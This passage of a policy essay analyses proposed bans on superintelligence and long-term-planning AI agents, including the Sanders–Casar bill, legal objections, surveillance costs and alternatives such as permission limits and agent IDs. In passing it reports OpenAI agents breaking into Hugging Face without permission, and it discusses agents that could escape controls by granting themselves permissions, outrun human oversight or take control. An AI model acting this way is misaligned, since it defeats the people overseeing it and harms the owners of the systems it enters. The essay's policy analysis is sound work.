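The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the closest bill to Cohen's proposal that Congress has considered. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and require approval before companies deploy advanced systems. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reported in November that the bill was still in committee. A statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presents the bill as making companies keep their word, since Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop developing AI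 that they could not operate safely.

The sponsors have given differing descriptions of what they would ban. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Under the definition Common Dreams reported when the sponsors unveiled the bill, a system must exceed human performance across most domains. Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

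The difference in wording matters for Cohen's exemption for imitators. A perfect imitation of a competent person would match human performance, so the summary's wording could forbid the kind of system he wants to exempt, while the later wording might allow it. Neither version depends on a system's goal or how far ahead it plans. This avoids the disputes over "prefers", "expects" and "long", but it also removes the main way of separating planners from other capable systems.

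The bill would also bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says that this means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to deceive humans, to modify one's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

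Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the leading models of 2026, because its sponsors said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both could be right if the list covers only the strongest models. But even a modest chatbot can write a convincing lie, so the bill would have to define the trait of deceiving humans carefully to avoid banning such products. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

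### Vague laws and criminal penalties

A vague prohibition lets officials choose whom to prosecute, and people who can't tell what it covers avoid lawful work as well. American courts can strike down a criminal law for either reason. They have been more tolerant of vague economic rules, partly because a business can ask a regulator what a rule means before it acts. An LTPA ban with fines and advance rulings would therefore be more likely to survive in court than one that relied on prison sentences.

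Under the Sanders–Casar bill, companies could lose the right to operate, and some individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Reason objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and go ahead anyway. If the definition is unclear, almost every researcher in the field knows that a project might be banned, so continuing it could look reckless.

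An LTPA ban with a loose definition would have the same effect on lawful research. A university group might want to train small agents with long horizons in order to study when they begin to resist interruption. Cohen needs such research because he expects better science to narrow the ban. But if the group had to guess whether its agents were "sufficiently capable", it might study something else. Exempting agents trained with less than a fixed amount of compute would protect the group, which is a good reason to keep a compute threshold in the law even though compute is a poor measure of planning.

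### Code as speech

In the United States, laws against writing or publishing software may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

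An LTPA ban could rely on the same distinction. Running 10,000 chips for three months to train an agent is much more like operating a factory than publishing an article, so a ban on training should be easier to defend than a ban on sharing the code. Limits on releasing a model's weights fall between the two. The weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, but researchers share them for the same reasons they share code.

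The law on what AI systems produce is less settled. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls free-speech protections for AI companies "legally ambiguous" and points to two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming close relationships with chatbots. Those cases concern the duties a company owes its users, so they may do little to settle whether the government can forbid a training run. Restrictions on publishing research would be the hardest to defend legally. MIRI's draft treaty includes limits on research, but Cohen's proposal doesn't depend on them.

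### Surveillance and the firms that can comply

Chip records and inspections would also give a government new powers of surveillance. At first these would affect only a few very rich companies, whose customers would hardly notice, but as training became more efficient, the government would monitor smaller and smaller projects. An official with access to companies' code and training records could pass them to a competitor or delay a political opponent's projects.

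The Sanders–Casar bill illustrates how much power a serious ban might require. According to Sanders and Casar, a new department would monitor leading systems at every stage of their life cycle and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Tom's Guide adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a potentially dangerous system from the internet or disable it. Independent courts and limits on the use of inspection data would reduce the danger of abuse, but they would also slow an agency meant to act before a catastrophe.

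Regulation can also protect the companies that are large enough to comply. If permits and inspections cost $20 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion on AI, but 40 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million. IFP's criteria for new policies include not creating machinery that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. This objection applies less to an LTPA ban itself, because the ban would also forbid the leading companies' most capable agents. Those companies would gain a greater advantage from the permits required for systems just below the ban's threshold.

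But power might also concentrate without a ban. IFP warns that a company which automates its own research could gain a large lead and use it to dominate markets or cyber operations. Gizmodo quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as saying that the best response to the danger of superintelligence is to "distribute it widely and give every person the ability to direct it." That would help against a company or government that kept a powerful system for itself, but not against the agents Cohen describes, because he worries that nobody would be able to direct them.

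### Limiting what agents may do

Gleb Tsipursky, whose job is helping organisations adopt AI, responded to the Sanders–Casar bill in Common Dreams by proposing to regulate what agents have permission to do. A program that summarises memos would face light rules. One that can log in to live systems, run code, spend money or change infrastructure would need limited credentials, human approval for important actions, strict logs and a reliable way to shut it down. He would also require independent testing before deployment and incident reports.

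He mainly argues that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, since a system either can or cannot reach a protected database. A rule based on authority is therefore much less vague than a ban on long-term planners. It would also cost less, because a company could still deploy a capable planner with restricted access. The companies that run agents would keep most of the records, so the government would have less need to track chips. Somebody would still have to define a "high-impact" action, but a mistake would usually mean an unnecessary approval step rather than a forbidden product.

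Permission rules don't protect against the danger that the ban is meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Tsipursky takes the incident as evidence for stricter access controls, which is reasonable for agents that people can still contain. But Cohen is concerned with agents that could get past such controls by giving themselves new permissions.

Human oversight may also be harder to provide than the proposal implies. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the EU AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, but that an agent may act faster than people can follow and complete irreversible transactions. There may be no safe state to return it to. They recommend technical standards and official guidance written for agents, including automated logs and systems that detect unusual behaviour.

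Shamir describes a narrower measure, proposed by Alan Chan, Kolt (a co-author of the 2024 proposal) and colleagues. Each agent would have an ID that records which system it belongs to, its past incidents and the other agents it has created. This would help a court find out who is responsible when two companies' agents cause damage together. The plan forbids nothing and should be cheap, though a full history of an agent's interactions could reveal a lot about its user. An escaped agent would also have no reason to keep its ID.

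### Slowing automated AI research

IFP would leave most agents alone and concentrate on AI systems that do AI research. It proposes that the government identify the research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Incentives would encourage companies that crossed a threshold to move staff and computing power to other work, such as safety research or new applications of existing models. IFP argues that this need not slow innovation overall, and that progress could still be much faster than it is today.

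This plan would burden companies little if the danger never appears, because the restrictions begin only when a company crosses a threshold. A sceptic who thinks the threshold is out of reach can therefore agree to it without giving anything up. Casar's newer idea has a similar target. Reason reports that in November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and suggested that it might attract some Republicans.

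Conditional thresholds still require someone to measure automation and decide when research has become automated enough to be dangerous, and METR's study of Anthropic has already led to a dispute about a similar threshold. There may be little time to settle the question. IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028, and a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032.

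The objections to state power also apply to the plan. IFP's 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chip exports, records of where American chips go, and more monitoring by intelligence agencies of foreign computing power. These measures are less intrusive than inspecting every large training run, but a later government could build a stricter system on them.

From Cohen's point of view, the plan could also encourage some of the wrong work, because a company that reduced its automated research could use the spare chips to deploy more agents, including long-term planners. Slower research would give safety researchers more time, but the plan would not stop a company from training a dangerous planner with methods it already had. IFP argues that without early preparation, a frightened public might demand something crude, such as a ban on new data centres.

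### Whether the ban would ever relax

Cohen accepts that a ban will certainly cover some harmless systems at first, but argues that better science should let governments narrow it. In the break-even example, if research cut the loss from banning harmless systems from $300 billion to $100 billion, the total loss would fall to $300 billion, and the ban would need to reduce the yearly risk by only 0.3 points.

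This reply is strongest against people who assume that the losses under the first version of the law would be permanent, but it is weaker on how long they would last. Cohen says that researchers don't yet have even a roadmap for a capable planner that would decline an opportunity to take control. His own argument also rules out the obvious way to prove that they had built one, so the proof would have to come largely from theory, which could take decades. Meanwhile, the banned systems would probably become more valuable as other technology improved.

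The regulator would also have a reason to keep the ban. People would blame it if it allowed an agent that escaped, but few would notice if the ban prevented a medicine from being developed. A legislature could counter this by making the ban expire after a few years unless legislators vote to renew it, and by requiring the regulator to publish what evidence would be enough to exempt a design. A danger of an expiry date is that companies would lobby hardest just before the vote, whether or not the science had improved.

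Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that the idea may need more careful academic study before legislators adopt anything that could be sufficient. He isn't asking governments to pass the whole law at once.
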